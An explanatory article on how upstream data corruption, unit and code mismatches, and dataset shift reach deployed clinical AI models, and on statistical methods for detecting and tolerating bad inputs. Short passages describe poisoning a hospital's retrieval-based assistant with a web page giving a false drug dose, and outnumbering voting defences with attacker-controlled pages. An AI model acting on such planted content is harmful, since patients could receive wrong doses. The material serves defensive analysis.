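# Upstream data corruption in deployed AI pipelines and who is responsible for catching it

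## How data from other organisations reaches a deployed model, and how it goes wrong

Upstream data corruption occurs when a deployed AI system receives wrong data from a source that its operator does not fully control. For example, a hospital's model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, uses blood results from a laboratory, readings from bedside monitors and diagnoses from doctors at other clinics. This upstream data reaches the model through a pipeline, the chain of systems that collects, moves, converts and stores it. Corruption is any difference, accidental or deliberate, between what a record contains and what it should contain.

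Bad data is a special problem for AI because it usually causes a silent failure, in which the system raises no error and keeps producing normal-looking outputs. For example, a risk model that receives a wrong but possible number still returns a risk estimate, whereas a payroll program that finds a word where it expects a number stops with an error.

A related problem appeared early in medicine. According to *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* (Lasko, Strobl and Stead, 2024), Homer Warner implemented the first probabilistic model of symptoms and disease in 1961, and it then failed on data from elsewhere. Models are far larger now, but they still depend on records that other people make. Three parties share the work: the sources that produce the data, the provider that builds or sells the AI system, and the deployer, which is the organisation that uses it.

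### One blood result, from analyser to clinician

Lactate rises in the blood when the body is under severe stress, and intensive care doctors measure it to judge how ill a patient with sepsis is. *Test Code LACS1 Lactate, Plasma*, a page in the test catalogue of the US health system Asante, gives adults a normal range of 0.5 to 2.2 millimoles per litre (mmol/L). It lists Mayo Clinic Laboratories in Rochester as the laboratory that runs the test, so a patient's result can come from another organisation.

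A machine called an analyser first measures the sample. Its manufacturer designs the method and the calibration, and laboratory staff operate it. The analyser sends a number to the laboratory information system, the laboratory's database, where staff or automatic rules decide whether to release the result. The laboratory also chooses the labels attached to the number: the patient's identifier, the unit, the normal range and usually a code from LOINC (Logical Observation Identifiers Names and Codes), an international catalogue of test names.

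An interface then sends the result to the hospital's electronic health record, commonly as a message in a format published by the standards body HL7 (Health Level Seven). In this format, the value sits in one field and the unit in the next, but the unit field is optional, so a message with the number 9 and no unit is valid. US rules make the laboratory responsible for the accuracy of this transfer, although *“Meaningful use” of electronic health records and its relevance to laboratories* points out that the laboratory may have no say in how a doctor's practice manages the receiving system.

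A vendor such as Epic supplies the record system, and the hospital configures it. *DEPLOYR* (Corbin, Maclay and colleagues, 2023) describes the rest of the path at Stanford. The researchers trained their models on de-identified records from more than 2.4 million patients, held in a research warehouse that a School of Medicine IT team maintains. Live predictions need fresher data, so the running models query the record system's working database through interfaces that Epic maintains. The data goes through several conversions between that database and the warehouse, so the researchers had to write a mapping that gives each live item the name and form it had during training.

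A clinician's click, such as an order for a test, or a timer that fires every 15 minutes can trigger a prediction. A program in the hospital's cloud account then gathers the patient's values into a row of numbers, called the feature vector, and the model calculates a score from it. The score goes back into the record as a column in the patient list, a message, or an alert that interrupts the clinician. An analyser manufacturer, a laboratory, a software vendor, a hospital and a research group have all contributed to the score.

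Input data can still differ from what a model expects after careful mapping. Kim, Schwede and colleagues (2025), in *Real time machine learning prediction of next generation sequencing test results*, built on the Stanford system to predict the result of a genetic test for blood cancers. They mapped the inputs carefully but found that the distributions still differed once the model went live. Then an update to the record system changed how it named medications. The model performed about as well in live use as on past data, with an AUROC of 0.77 against 0.76. AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The live figure has a confidence interval from 0.66 to 0.87, so a moderate loss could have gone unnoticed.

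### Units and codes that differ between sites

Laboratory results are often sent on to a second hospital. In *Analysis of laboratory data transmission between two healthcare institutions*, Luu, Campbell and colleagues (2024) traced this transfer step by step. They created the same simulated patient at a medical centre in Omaha and a children's hospital in Dallas, entered results for nine tests at each, and sent them across a widely used exchange platform. The values came from a quality programme in which many laboratories measure portions of one reference specimen, so any difference between the two hospitals came from instruments and conventions.

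For D-dimer, a marker of clotting, Omaha reported 278.721 nanograms per millilitre and Dallas reported 0.368 micrograms per millilitre, both under the same LOINC code. A program that ignores the units would read Omaha's result as more than 700 times Dallas's. For troponin I, a marker of heart damage, converting units would not fix the mismatch. Omaha's instrument gave 14 picograms per millilitre and Dallas's gave 44.1, but Dallas treats anything up to 45 as normal, while Omaha's limit is 21.

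Of the six tests whose manufacturers had not aligned their results, three carried different codes at the two hospitals. One of the two screens on which the receiving hospital displays outside results did not show the specimen type. Another common view hides units and normal ranges until the clinician hovers over the number. Luu and colleagues also note that the federal laboratory rules typically apply only until a result reaches the first receiving system and do not govern exchange between hospitals. Because the study used one simulated patient and two sites, it can show that these losses happen but provides little evidence of how often.

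In *Encoding laboratory testing data*, Cholan, Pappas and colleagues (2022) compared the LOINC codes in use at five US medical centres with the codes that test manufacturers recommend for the same tests, and found that 136 of 331 (41%) did not match. Manufacturers had drawn up catalogues of recommended codes to prevent such mismatches. Excluding COVID-19 tests, the mismatch rate varied widely between centres, with 5 of 22 tests differing at one and 106 of 197 at another.

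*Harmonizing Logical Observation Identifiers Names and Codes (LOINC) Codes and Units* (Naliyatthaliyazchayil and Stenerson, 2026) reports on 6.34 billion laboratory records from a database of about 10 million US cancer patients. Of these records, 73.1% had the expected unit for their code, and about 7% had no unit. Some of the mismatches were harmless, because they included equivalent units under another name. An automatic repair procedure raised the share with the expected unit to 99.7%. Because the same table defined the correct units and guided the repairs, this figure shows that the records became consistent but doesn't establish that they were accurate.

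### Sensor streams and retrieved documents

A bedside monitor or a wearable sends readings continuously, and nobody releases each one as a laboratory does with its results. The device maker's software filters the raw signal, and the maker can change the filtering with an update. A gateway on the hospital's network may average the signal down to one reading a minute, and the record system files each reading under the time from the device's clock. The hospital's engineers control the device's placement, upkeep and settings.

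*Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026), a review from a working group hosted by the UK medicines regulator, describes an evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening. A small software update to the mammography equipment changed the brightness values in the images, and the share of women the system flagged for recall tripled, even though the AI model had not changed.

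Documents take another route, called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Someone publishes a treatment guideline, a manual or a web page, and the deployer's software copies it, splits it into passages and indexes them. When a user asks a question, a search program finds the passages most similar to it and gives them to a language model along with the question, and the model answers from them. The author controls the original text and may revise or withdraw it after it has been copied. The deployer decides which sources to index and how often to refresh them, and the provider shapes how the model uses what it receives.

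A laboratory value comes with a unit field and a normal range that a program can test, but a sentence has neither. "Give 50 mg" and "give 500 mg" are equally well formed, and the search program ranks them by how relevant they look. Provenance, a record of where data came from and what happened to it on the way, is therefore more important for documents than for numbers.

### Five kinds of corruption

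The simplest kind of corruption is a wrong value, which can occur when a machine drifts out of calibration, a nurse mistypes a digit, or a program converts a value incorrectly. Even the reference material for data checks can contain wrong values. *3020138* (Andryc, 2021), a wiki page that recommends plausible limits for lactate, equates 2.3 mmol/L with 41.4 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), but the correct figure is about 20.7 mg/dL. The page's figure is the result of multiplying by 18, the conversion factor for glucose, instead of 9, the factor for lactate.

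A value can also be correct while its label or code is wrong. The Dallas hospital in the study by Luu and colleagues filed its high-sensitivity troponin test under the code for the standard test. Anyone who pools results by code would mix two tests that need different cut-offs.

Values can also be missing or late. FinnGen's *Lactate [Moles/volume] in Serum or Plasma*, a summary of Finnish laboratory data, lists 3,715 lactate records from 1,719 people with neither a value nor a unit. Results can also appear to be missing because of how they are coded. *A distributed analysis approach for pharmacovigilance data from electronic medical records* describes a project across German university hospitals in which researchers had to adapt their list of codes to what each hospital supplied, because otherwise more patients appeared to have no result. The Asante catalogue lists its lactate result as available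 the same day or within one to two days, so a score that has to warn of sepsis within hours would often run without it.

A correct value can be attached to the wrong person, for instance when someone swaps the labels on two tubes or merges the records of two patients with the same name. A check on the number alone is unlikely to catch the error, because each number is a true measurement of somebody. Laboratories therefore compare a new result with the same patient's earlier ones. *Errors within the total laboratory testing process* states that staff may notice up to 85% of reported identification errors before release. That percentage does not account for swaps that nobody ever noticed.

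Finally, someone may poison the data, which means deliberately placing false or malicious data where a model will train on it or retrieve it. An attacker might post a web page with a false dose for a drug, worded so that a hospital's AI assistant will fetch it when a doctor asks about that drug. An attack during training can involve roughly 0.001% of the data, according to slides by Apostol Vassilev of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Poisoning can be harder to catch than accidental corruption because an attacker can study the checks and choose data that passes them.

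### Dataset shift

A record is corrupted when it does not match the truth. Dataset shift is a difference between the data a model was built on and the data it now receives, and it can happen even when every record is accurate. If X is the inputs and Y is the outcome the model predicts, then P(X) describes how often each set of inputs occurs, P(Y) how common each outcome is, and P(Y|X) how likely an outcome is for a patient with given inputs.

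Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, define three forms by what changes and what stays fixed:

| Form | What changes | What stays fixed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(X) | P(Y\|X) | A hospital begins to treat older patients |
| Label shift | P(Y) | P(X\|Y), how patients with a given outcome look | Flu becomes more common in winter |
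| Concept shift | P(Y\|X) | P(X) | A new guideline lowers the blood sugar level that counts as diabetes |

Rotalinti and colleagues use looser definitions that name only the part that changes, and real events often change several parts at once.

Data can shift without being corrupted, as when a population ages, and corruption can leave the distributions almost unchanged, as when two patients' blood tubes are swapped and both records become wrong. Large-scale corruption does cause a shift, and a statistical test that compares two batches of data may flag it, but the test cannot distinguish a change in the patients from a fault in the pipeline. If the patients have changed, the model may need retraining. If the pipeline is faulty, somebody needs to repair it, and a model retrained on the faulty data would break again once the pipeline was repaired.

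### A worked example: lactate in the wrong unit

Take an invented sepsis score with lactate as its only input, in mmol/L:

log-odds = −4 + 0.8 × lactate, and risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds))

A healthy lactate of 1 mmol/L gives log-odds of −3.2 and a predicted risk of about 4%. If the laboratory starts reporting in mg/dL, the same sample arrives as 9, because 1 mmol/L of lactate equals about 9 mg/dL. The log-odds become −4 + 7.2 = 3.2, and the predicted risk rises to about 96%.

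The hospital has input validation, meaning automatic checks on data before a model uses it. Here it is a range check, and it works as designed when it accepts the 9, because real patients can have readings that high. *Hyperlactatemia and altered lactate kinetics are associated with excess mortality in sepsis* (Rezar, Mamandipoor and colleagues, 2022) studied 10,724 patients with sepsis in US intensive care. In 9.8% of them, lactate peaked between 5 and 10 mmol/L on the first day, and 43% of that group died in hospital. A check that rejected 9 would therefore discard readings the score is meant to catch. *First-day lactate trajectories and subsequent in-hospital mortality in cardiogenic shock* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) set a much higher limit, accepting values up to 50 mmol/L, and the highest values it kept were 27 and 26.

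With a limit of 50, the check would pass every mg/dL result from a patient whose true lactate was below about 5.5 mmol/L. In the data of Rezar and colleagues, 86% of patients had a peak lactate below 5 mmol/L. The check would reject only results from the sickest patients.

A check on the daily median would catch the switch, even though no single value would reveal it. Among patients who peaked below 5 mmol/L, the median peak was 1.7 mmol/L, which is about 15 mg/dL. A ninefold overnight rise in a ward's median would be too large to reflect a real change in its patients.

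A check on the overall median can miss a unit change at one source, so it has to run separately for each. *Potential source of bias in AI models* describes how intensive care units get lactate results from both bedside blood gas machines and the central laboratory. If only the central laboratory switched units, and it supplied a tenth of the results, the overall median would rise only to what had been roughly the 56th percentile. The median is also unreliable for resolving individual cases. When two conversions of a doubtful record both give a possible value, Naliyatthaliyazchayil and Stenerson choose the one nearer the median for that test. For a lone lactate of 9 with no unit, that rule would pick 1 mmol/L, which is more likely to be right across a population but wrong for a patient whose lactate really is 9 mmol/L.

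The switch changes P(X), because the recorded numbers grow, and P(Y|X), because a recorded 9 used to mean a patient in grave danger and now means a healthy one. Infrastructure shift is a better name for this than covariate shift or concept shift in the strict sense, neither of which fits. The change comes from how the data is extracted and converted, while the patients and their care stay the same.

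Data errors can also make the predicted risk too low. Suppose a patient's true lactate is 6.5, for a risk of about 77%, but the result never arrives. Many models need a value for every input, so the pipeline fills the gap with a normal value of 1 and the model outputs a risk of 4%. This rule is often reasonable. Lasko and colleagues explain that clinicians often order a measurement because they suspect an abnormal result, so the lack of one carries information, and frequently it is good news. The rule fails when the doctor did order the test and the pipeline lost the result. A false 4% gives nobody a reason to check the patient, so it is harder to catch than a false 96%, which brings somebody to the bedside who may well see that the patient is fine. The range check described earlier can also cause this error if the pipeline treats a rejected value as missing.

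The same change of unit can produce either mistake, even if the laboratory follows the coding rules. Lactate has one code for moles per volume, LOINC's *Lactate [Moles/volume] in Serum or Plasma*, and another for mass per volume, LOINC's *Lactate [Mass/volume] in Serum or Plasma*, so a laboratory that changes its unit should also change its code. If it does, a feature table that looks only for the old code finds nothing and fills in 1, and every patient looks well. A feature table that accepts any code from the LOINC group for lactate in serum or plasma, which includes both codes, picks up the 9 without the unit, and healthy patients look gravely ill. The second design is a reasonable one, given how differently hospitals code the same test.

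In that second case every component met its own specification. The analyser measured the sample correctly. The laboratory sent the right number, unit and code in a valid message, and the health record stored all of them. The feature table returned the latest lactate, the range check passed a number that occurs in living patients, and the model's arithmetic was correct. The model's developers had no reason to know that the laboratory had changed its unit, nor did the laboratory have any reason to know that a model multiplied its number by 0.8.

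## What theory says about detecting bad inputs and tolerating bad sources

In the lactate example every component met its specification, so the hospital could have discovered the change of unit only from the numbers. Statisticians have developed tests that compare new data with old, and methods that give a usable answer when some of the data is bad and nobody knows which part.

### Comparing two batches of data

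A two-sample test measures the difference between a reference batch, such as last month's records, and a new one, and raises an alarm if the difference exceeds a threshold. Some difference always arises by chance, so the operator picks a significance level, usually 5%, which limits how often the test raises an alarm when nothing has changed. The test's power is the chance that it detects a real change of a given size.

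The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is a common way to compare two batches of a single input. For each possible value, it finds the share of each batch at or below that value, and it uses the largest gap between the two shares. If 90% of last month's lactates were 4 or lower and only 5% of today's are, the gap at 4 is 85 percentage points.

Dolin and colleagues describe how to set a threshold for almost any measure of difference. The operator pools the two batches, shuffles the records into two new batches of the same sizes, and measures the difference again. Repeating this 1,000 times shows how large a difference chance alone produces. If fewer than 5% of the shuffled differences are as large as the original one, the test raises an alarm.

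A model with many inputs needs a measure that covers them all together, because each input can look normal while the combinations are wrong. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, developed one, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It takes a function f of a record, compares the average of f under the two distributions P and Q, and searches a class of functions F for the largest difference:

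MMD = the largest value, over all f in F, of (average of f under P − average of f under Q)

The choice of F matters. If F is too small, it misses real differences, and if it is too rich, some function will separate any two finite batches by chance. Gretton and colleagues use smooth functions built from a kernel, k, which is a formula for how similar two records are. The search then has an exact solution:

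MMD² = average k within the old batch + average k within the new batch − 2 × average k between the batches

When nothing has changed, records are as similar across the batches as within them, so the terms roughly cancel. With a Gaussian kernel, in which similarity fades smoothly with distance, the true MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. The test can therefore detect a change in a distribution's shape even when its mean and variance stay the same.

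If similarity never exceeds 1 and each batch has m records, a threshold of √(2/m) × (1 + √(2 ln(1/α))) keeps the false-alarm rate at or below α, whatever the data looks like. At α = 5%, the threshold is 0.49 for batches of 100 records and 0.049 for batches of 10,000. Gretton and colleagues call such thresholds conservative and get a more sensitive test by approximating how the measure behaves in large batches.

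No test can offer a similar guarantee about misses. Gretton and colleagues show this by drawing m² records from P and letting Q pick at random from that list. The two distributions differ, because Q can produce only the values on the list. Yet more than 60% of the time, a batch of m records from Q contains no repeats and is then equivalent to a fresh batch from P. A hospital can therefore set its false-alarm rate for every situation, but it can guarantee a detection rate only for kinds of change it has specified in advance.

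### Recovering the true rate of disease from a model's predictions

A model's predictions summarise its inputs, so an operator can also compare predictions from two periods. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) describes a hypothetical pneumonia model trained on chest X-rays in August, when 0.1% of patients had the disease. In January it flags 5% of patients. The clinic wants to know the real rate but has no confirmed diagnoses yet.

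Their method, black box shift estimation, relies on the label shift assumption: pneumonia has become more or less common, but patients who have it look the same as before, and so do patients who don't. The model then makes each kind of mistake as often as it used to. A confusion matrix, C, holds those rates, with one entry for how often patients with true outcome j receive prediction i. If μ lists the share of patients who now receive each prediction and q lists the unknown new frequencies of the outcomes, then

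μ = C q, and therefore q = C⁻¹ μ

For a yes-or-no outcome this reduces to

true rate = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

Suppose a model flags 80% of patients with pneumonia and 5% of those without it. If it flags 8% of patients in a quiet month, the true rate is (0.08 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 4%, half the flagged share. If it flags 23% during an outbreak, the true rate is 24%, slightly above the flagged share. Lipton and colleagues acknowledge that epidemiologists worked on a similar correction for screening tests in the 1960s.

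The method also needs examples of every outcome in the old data, and a matrix that has an inverse. In the yes-or-no case, the model must flag sick and healthy patients at different rates. A weak model can meet this condition but still give poor estimates. If it flags 30% of sick patients and 20% of healthy ones, the formula divides by 0.1, so a one-point error in the share flagged becomes a ten-point error in the estimate. *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (2022) describes the same sensitivity to small errors in the matrix itself. The main alternative adjusts the model's predicted probabilities by maximum likelihood, and *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) compares the two. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) still ranks both approaches as the state of the art, and notes that such estimates need a reasonably accurate model.

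A pipeline fault breaks the label shift assumption, but the formula can still produce a plausible estimate. If a change of unit makes the pneumonia model flag 50% of patients, the estimated rate is 60%, which looks like an epidemic. Adjusting the model for an epidemic would then make the damage worse. The estimate is impossible, and so exposes the fault, only in extreme cases, such as 113% when the model flags 90%. Lipton and colleagues suggest a better check, in which the operator reweights the old records to match the estimated new frequencies and compares them with the new inputs using a kernel test such as MMD. The difference should be small after a real outbreak but large after a change of unit, because no mixture of last month's sick and healthy patients would produce this month's numbers.

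### How well the tests work in experiments

In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared these methods on two standard collections of small images, one of handwritten digits and one of photographs. They altered the data, for example by adding noise, rotating images or removing examples of one class, and then ran the tests on between 10 and 10,000 images. The best method ran a separate Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each of the model's output probabilities. It detected 47% of the shifts when given 100 images, 70% when given 1,000 and 79% when given 10,000. It worked well even for changes that violated the label shift assumption.

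Changes that affected only some of the images were much harder to detect. When the researchers altered a tenth of the images, the best method detected 25% of shifts from 100 images and 66% from 10,000. It detected faint noise only 10% of the time, even with 10,000 images. These percentages don't carry over directly to hospital records, but a fault at one of several laboratories also alters only a fraction of the records.

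Rabanser and colleagues also found that a detected shift in the data does not always harm the model. Their tests found a difference between the digit collection's original training and test images, a split that researchers had long treated as random. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, but this did not hurt the model. To separate harmful shifts from harmless ones, the researchers trained a second model to distinguish old images from new ones, picked the images it most confidently classified as new, and checked the original model's accuracy on those. This requires correct labels for only 0.1% to 1% of the batch.

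### Errors that leave no trace in the inputs

Suppose that a software fault attaches each lactate result to the next patient in the queue. The ward still records the same set of results, so if lactate is the model's only input, as in the invented sepsis score, neither P(X) nor the distribution of predicted risks changes. But P(Y|X) changes completely, because a patient's recorded lactate is now unrelated to that patient's illness, and the AUROC falls to about 0.5.

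No test on the inputs can detect this, however much data it has. A test's result depends only on the records it receives, and those follow the same distribution as before, so it raises alarms at its usual false-alarm rate. A change in medical practice, such as a new guideline that redefines a disease, can have the same effect. Testing more input variables helps with the queue fault, because lactate would stop rising and falling with blood pressure and a test on the combination could detect that. It doesn't help with the guideline, because detecting a change in P(Y|X) alone requires true outcomes.

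A single false record is also undetectable if its values are plausible. Replacing one record in a batch of n changes the share of records at or below any value by at most 1/n. With 680 records in each of two batches, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test at the 5% level flags a difference only if those shares differ by at least about 0.074 at some value, and one record contributes at most 0.0015. If the batches were otherwise identical, about 50 records would have to be wrong in the same direction for the test to flag a difference.

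Methods that judge records one at a time look for unusual values. In *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025) define a data anomaly as an input that the training distribution could not produce. A false lactate of 9 is a value it could produce, so detecting the error requires information from outside the record, such as a second blood sample.

### Sample sizes and false alarms

Missing values are among the easiest faults to measure, because a program only has to count them. Suppose that 10% of lactate results are normally missing and a fault raises this to 15%. For a test at 5% significance with 80% power, the number of records needed in each window is approximately

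n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution for the chosen significance and power. This gives 7.84 × 0.2175 / 0.0025, or about 680 records. A unit that orders 40 lactates a day would need 17 days to fill the new window, and all that time the model would be running on the faulty data.

The number of records needed depends far more on the size of the change than on anything else in the formula. Detecting a rise from 10% to 30% takes about 60 records per window, while detecting a rise from 10% to 11% takes nearly 15,000. Mixing sources makes a change in one of them look smaller. If one laboratory supplies a tenth of the results and its missing rate jumps from 10% to 60%, the overall rate rises only from 10% to 15%. Detecting that rise takes about 680 records, 68 of them from the faulty laboratory,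 whereas a test on that laboratory alone would need fewer than 20.

However, testing every source and every input separately can produce many false alarms. Testing each of a model's 91 inputs daily at p < 0.05 produces an average of about 4.6 false alarms a day (91 × 0.05) when nothing is wrong. If the tests are independent, only about one day in 100 has no false alarms. Staff who receive alarms at that rate have little reason to investigate each one.

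The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. Each of the 91 tests then raises an alarm only at p < 0.00055, and the chance of any false alarm on a given day is at most 5%. But with 680 records per window, the power to detect the rise from 10% to 15% falls from 80% to about 25%, and restoring it takes about 1,600 records. Even so, Rabanser and colleagues found that many separate tests with this correction worked about as well as one kernel test on everything together.

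Very large windows have the opposite problem. With about 58,000 records per window, a test has an 80% chance of flagging a rise in missing values from 10% to 10.5%, which may make no difference to any patient. A hospital therefore has to decide how large a change matters as well as how sure it wants to be that a change is real.

### Monitoring with guaranteed error rates

Dolin and colleagues argue that hospitals should build their monitoring on tests of this kind. They cite a review that found that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had a plan for surveillance after deployment. They say current checks are mostly manual and occasional, and rely on averages that can hide a decline in performance for one group of patients. A formal test has a stated false-alarm rate and others can reproduce its results, which also makes it suitable for regulators.

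Their proposal has two stages. The hospital first tests whether the data has changed. If it has, the hospital tests whether the model's performance M has fallen by more than a tolerable margin τ:

null hypothesis: M(before) − M(now) ≤ τ
alternative: M(before) − M(now) > τ

Two additional tests check whether performance is below a fixed minimum and whether the model's mistakes have moved to different kinds of patients while its average performance stayed the same.

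Comparing inputs doesn't require true outcomes, but every test for performance or concept shift does. An 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 90% to 85%, at 5% significance and with no margin, requires the true outcomes of about 540 patients in each period. With a margin of two points, the number rises to about 1,500, because the test must show that accuracy fell by more than two points. Detecting the same fall in sensitivity, the share of true cases that the model catches, requires more patients because only those with the disease count. If 5% of patients have the disease, finding 540 cases requires about 10,800 patients.

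Dolin and colleagues treat this shortage of labels as the main open problem. Their suggestions include choosing which patients to label, so that each label gives the test more information, and using substitutes for the true outcome, such as billing codes, or readmission within 30 days in place of a 90-day outcome. They warn that substitutes can be noisy and degrade over time. Billing codes are also upstream data, so one faulty interface could corrupt both a model's inputs and the labels meant to check it.

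Dolin and colleagues consider three rival approaches. A model that keeps learning from new data adapts quickly, but it needs frequent labels, can fit random fluctuations, and has no fixed version for a regulator to examine. Bayesian change-point detection estimates when a change occurred but not where, and it depends on prior assumptions that hospitals can rarely justify. Conformal methods, which track how unusual new cases look, assume that the order of the records carries no information. Dolin and colleagues call this assumption fragile in healthcare, where records from the same patient or site resemble each other.

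That last objection also applies to the paper's own proposal, which assumes that records within each window are independent. If each patient contributes four records and the correlation between them is 0.5, a simple test designed for a 5% false-alarm rate raises false alarms about 21% of the time. The hospital can avoid this by keeping one record per patient or by keeping each patient's records together when shuffling, but it then has fewer independent observations and less statistical power. The work is a position paper that reports no hospital trial, and it covers only predictive models, not language models. Its case for stating error rates in advance is still strong, because the informal alternatives also have error rates, which are unknown.

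Tests on inputs also depend on an assumption they cannot check. Dolin and colleagues list a change in laboratory units as an example of covariate shift, in which P(Y|X) stays fixed, although P(Y|X) changed in the lactate example. The test would raise an alarm in either case, but an operator who believed it was covariate shift would look for a change in the patients.

### Why a median survives bad values

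Since tests miss some faults and take days or weeks to find others, it helps if a system can tolerate bad data. The usual starting point is a model of contamination that the statistician Peter Huber introduced in 1964. A share 1 − ε of the data comes from the distribution of interest, and the remaining share ε comes from some other distribution, about which the model assumes nothing:

P = (1 − ε) × P(good) + ε × Q

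Nine lactate results of 1.0, 1.2, 1.4, 1.5, 1.7, 1.8, 2.0, 2.1 and 2.3 have a mean and median of 1.7. If the last result loses its decimal point and arrives as 23, the mean rises to 4.0 and the median stays at 1.7. One bad value can move a mean by any amount because the mean depends on how large the value is, while the median depends only on which values lie above and below it.

If a tenth of the data in a large batch is bad, the median can shift as far as the 44th or 56th percentile of the good data. If 40% is bad, it can shift to the 17th or 83rd, and once half is bad, it can take any value. Collecting more records does not remove this error, because the number of bad records grows in proportion to the number of good ones.

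The same property makes a median across all sources a poor way to detect a fault in one of them. A median also needs several values of the same quantity, so it cannot protect a sepsis score that receives only one lactate value for a patient.

### Learning from several untrusted sources

In Huber's model, bad records are scattered through the data, but in a pipeline they usually arrive together, from one laboratory or one interface. Mingda Qiao and Gregory Valiant studied this case in 2018. In their model, each source supplies a batch of k records, and a share ε of the sources may supply anything, including data an attacker designed after seeing the honest batches. They proved that the error in estimating how often each category occurs can be as small as about ε/√k, plus an allowance for honest differences between the good sources. If a tenth of the sources are bad and every source supplies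 100 records, the grouping reduces the unavoidable error from the order of 10% to the order of 1%. A large batch gives a close estimate of its source's frequencies, so a false batch has to resemble the honest ones to avoid standing out, and then it can do little damage.

Konstantinov and Lampert (2019), in *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources*, considered the more general task of training a predictive model, and they did not assume that most sources are good. Their learner has a small reference dataset that it trusts. For each source i, the algorithm looks for the model whose error rate differs most between the source's data and the reference data. That difference is the source's discrepancy, dᵢ. The algorithm then chooses weights αᵢ, which add up to 1, to minimise

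Σ αᵢ dᵢ + λ √(Σ αᵢ² / mᵢ)

where mᵢ is the number of records from source i. The first term moves weight towards sources that resemble the reference data. The second moves it towards using as many records as possible, and λ sets the balance. A very large λ amounts to trusting everybody, and λ = 0 amounts to trusting only the closest source.

One experiment divided images of animals among 59 sources and a clean reference set, with 500 images in each, and corrupted between 0 and 59 of the sources. Some corruptions resembled pipeline faults, such as shuffling the order of the input columns or swapping the red and blue channels. Methods based on medians worked reasonably well while fewer than half of the sources were corrupt, and failed beyond that. With 50 corrupt sources, the weighting method did significantly better than a median of the sources' predictions in 504 of 510 comparisons. When every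 source was corrupt, it did as well as training on the reference set alone, the best possible result in that case.

The gain was smaller on real differences between sources. When the task was to classify reviews of 957 Amazon products as positive or negative, with the other products' reviews as the untrusted sources, the method's error rate was 28.9%, compared with 30.1% for training on the 100 trusted reviews alone and 31.2% for training on everything. Once a model is deployed, the method does not protect it from bad records that arrive after training. The method also weights whole sources, so one false record from a good laboratory keeps its full influence. Finally, someone must check the reference data and its labels before training and keep them current as patients and equipment change.

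### Majority votes and shared origins

When several sources report the same fact, a system can take the majority answer. Suppose that five sources each answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient is allergic to penicillin, and that each is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only when at least three of them are:

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.0086

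That is about 0.9%, less than a tenth of the error rate of a single source. If all five copied their answer from one record, they are all right or all wrong together, and the majority is wrong 10% of the time. Partial copying falls between the two, but the benefit disappears quickly:

| Sources, out of five, that copy one origin | Chance of a wrong majority |
|---|---|
| None | 0.9% |
| Two | 2.8% |
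| Three or more | 10% |

If three of five sources copy the same error, they can outvote the other two. Voting defences for retrieval-augmented generation have this weakness when an attacker can publish three of the five pages the search returns. Human checkers have it too when they all read the same wrong screen.

Sources can also share a fault without copying each other. Two laboratories may buy the same analyser, or five hospitals may install the same faulty code table. If a shared fault makes all the sources wrong at once 1% of the time, the majority will be wrong at least 1% of the time, even with hundreds of sources.

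Agreement between sources is weak evidence that they are right. Five independent sources that are each wrong 10% of the time would all be correct in only 59% of cases, so if they almost never disagree, either they are more accurate than assumed or they share an origin. The deployer cannot tell which from the answers alone and needs to know where each source's data comes from.

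## Experiments with errors put into records and sensor readings

Researchers can use statistical theory to predict which errors a test will detect, but not how much an undetected error will damage a particular model. To measure the damage, they take data they trust, add errors that could arise by accident, and compare the model's outputs before and after. Because they know the correct values, they can attribute any difference to the added errors.

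These experiments can't show how often the errors occur in practice, because the researchers choose how many to add. They measure only the second factor in

share of outputs harmed = share of inputs with the error × share of those inputs that lead to a bad output

Suppose a model responds badly to two thirds of the notes that contain a certain error. The model produces about 670 bad outputs per 100,000 notes if 1 note in 100 contains the error, and about 7 if 1 in 10,000 does.

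### Searching for the most damaging pattern of errors

Gaps in real data tend to follow patterns. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing ML Pipelines with Adversarial Data Corruption*, examined 398 public census tables and found that, for 91% of the columns with gaps, a program could accurately predict from the other columns which values were missing. They then built SAVAGE, a program that searches for the realistic pattern of errors that harms a model most.

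The user sets the type of error, such as missing values or wrong labels, and the largest share of records it may affect. A candidate pattern consists of a group of records, defined by conditions on a few columns, and the probability of an error within that group. SAVAGE searches for the worst pattern at two levels:

- The upper level chooses the columns. It tries each one alone, keeps the few that do the most damage, adds another column to each of those, and stops when additions no longer make the model worse. This method is called beam search.
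- The lower level sets the ranges and the probability for each choice of columns. It tries some settings at random, separates the most damaging from the rest, and then favours settings that resemble the damaging group. This is a form of Bayesian optimisation.

In each trial, SAVAGE corrupts the training data, runs the whole pipeline, including any automatic cleaning, and scores the resulting model on separate test data. It needs only that score, so it works without access to the pipeline's internal workings.

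An invented example shows why the pattern matters so much. Of 1,000 patients, 180 have a high lactate and 80 of those die, while 820 have a normal lactate and 20 of those die. The pipeline loses 80 lactate results and fills each gap with a normal value:

| Recorded lactate | Share who die, complete data | After losing 80 results at random | After losing the 80 results of patients with high lactate who died |
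|---|---|---|---|
| High | 44% | 44% | 0% |
| Normal | 2% | 3% | 11% |

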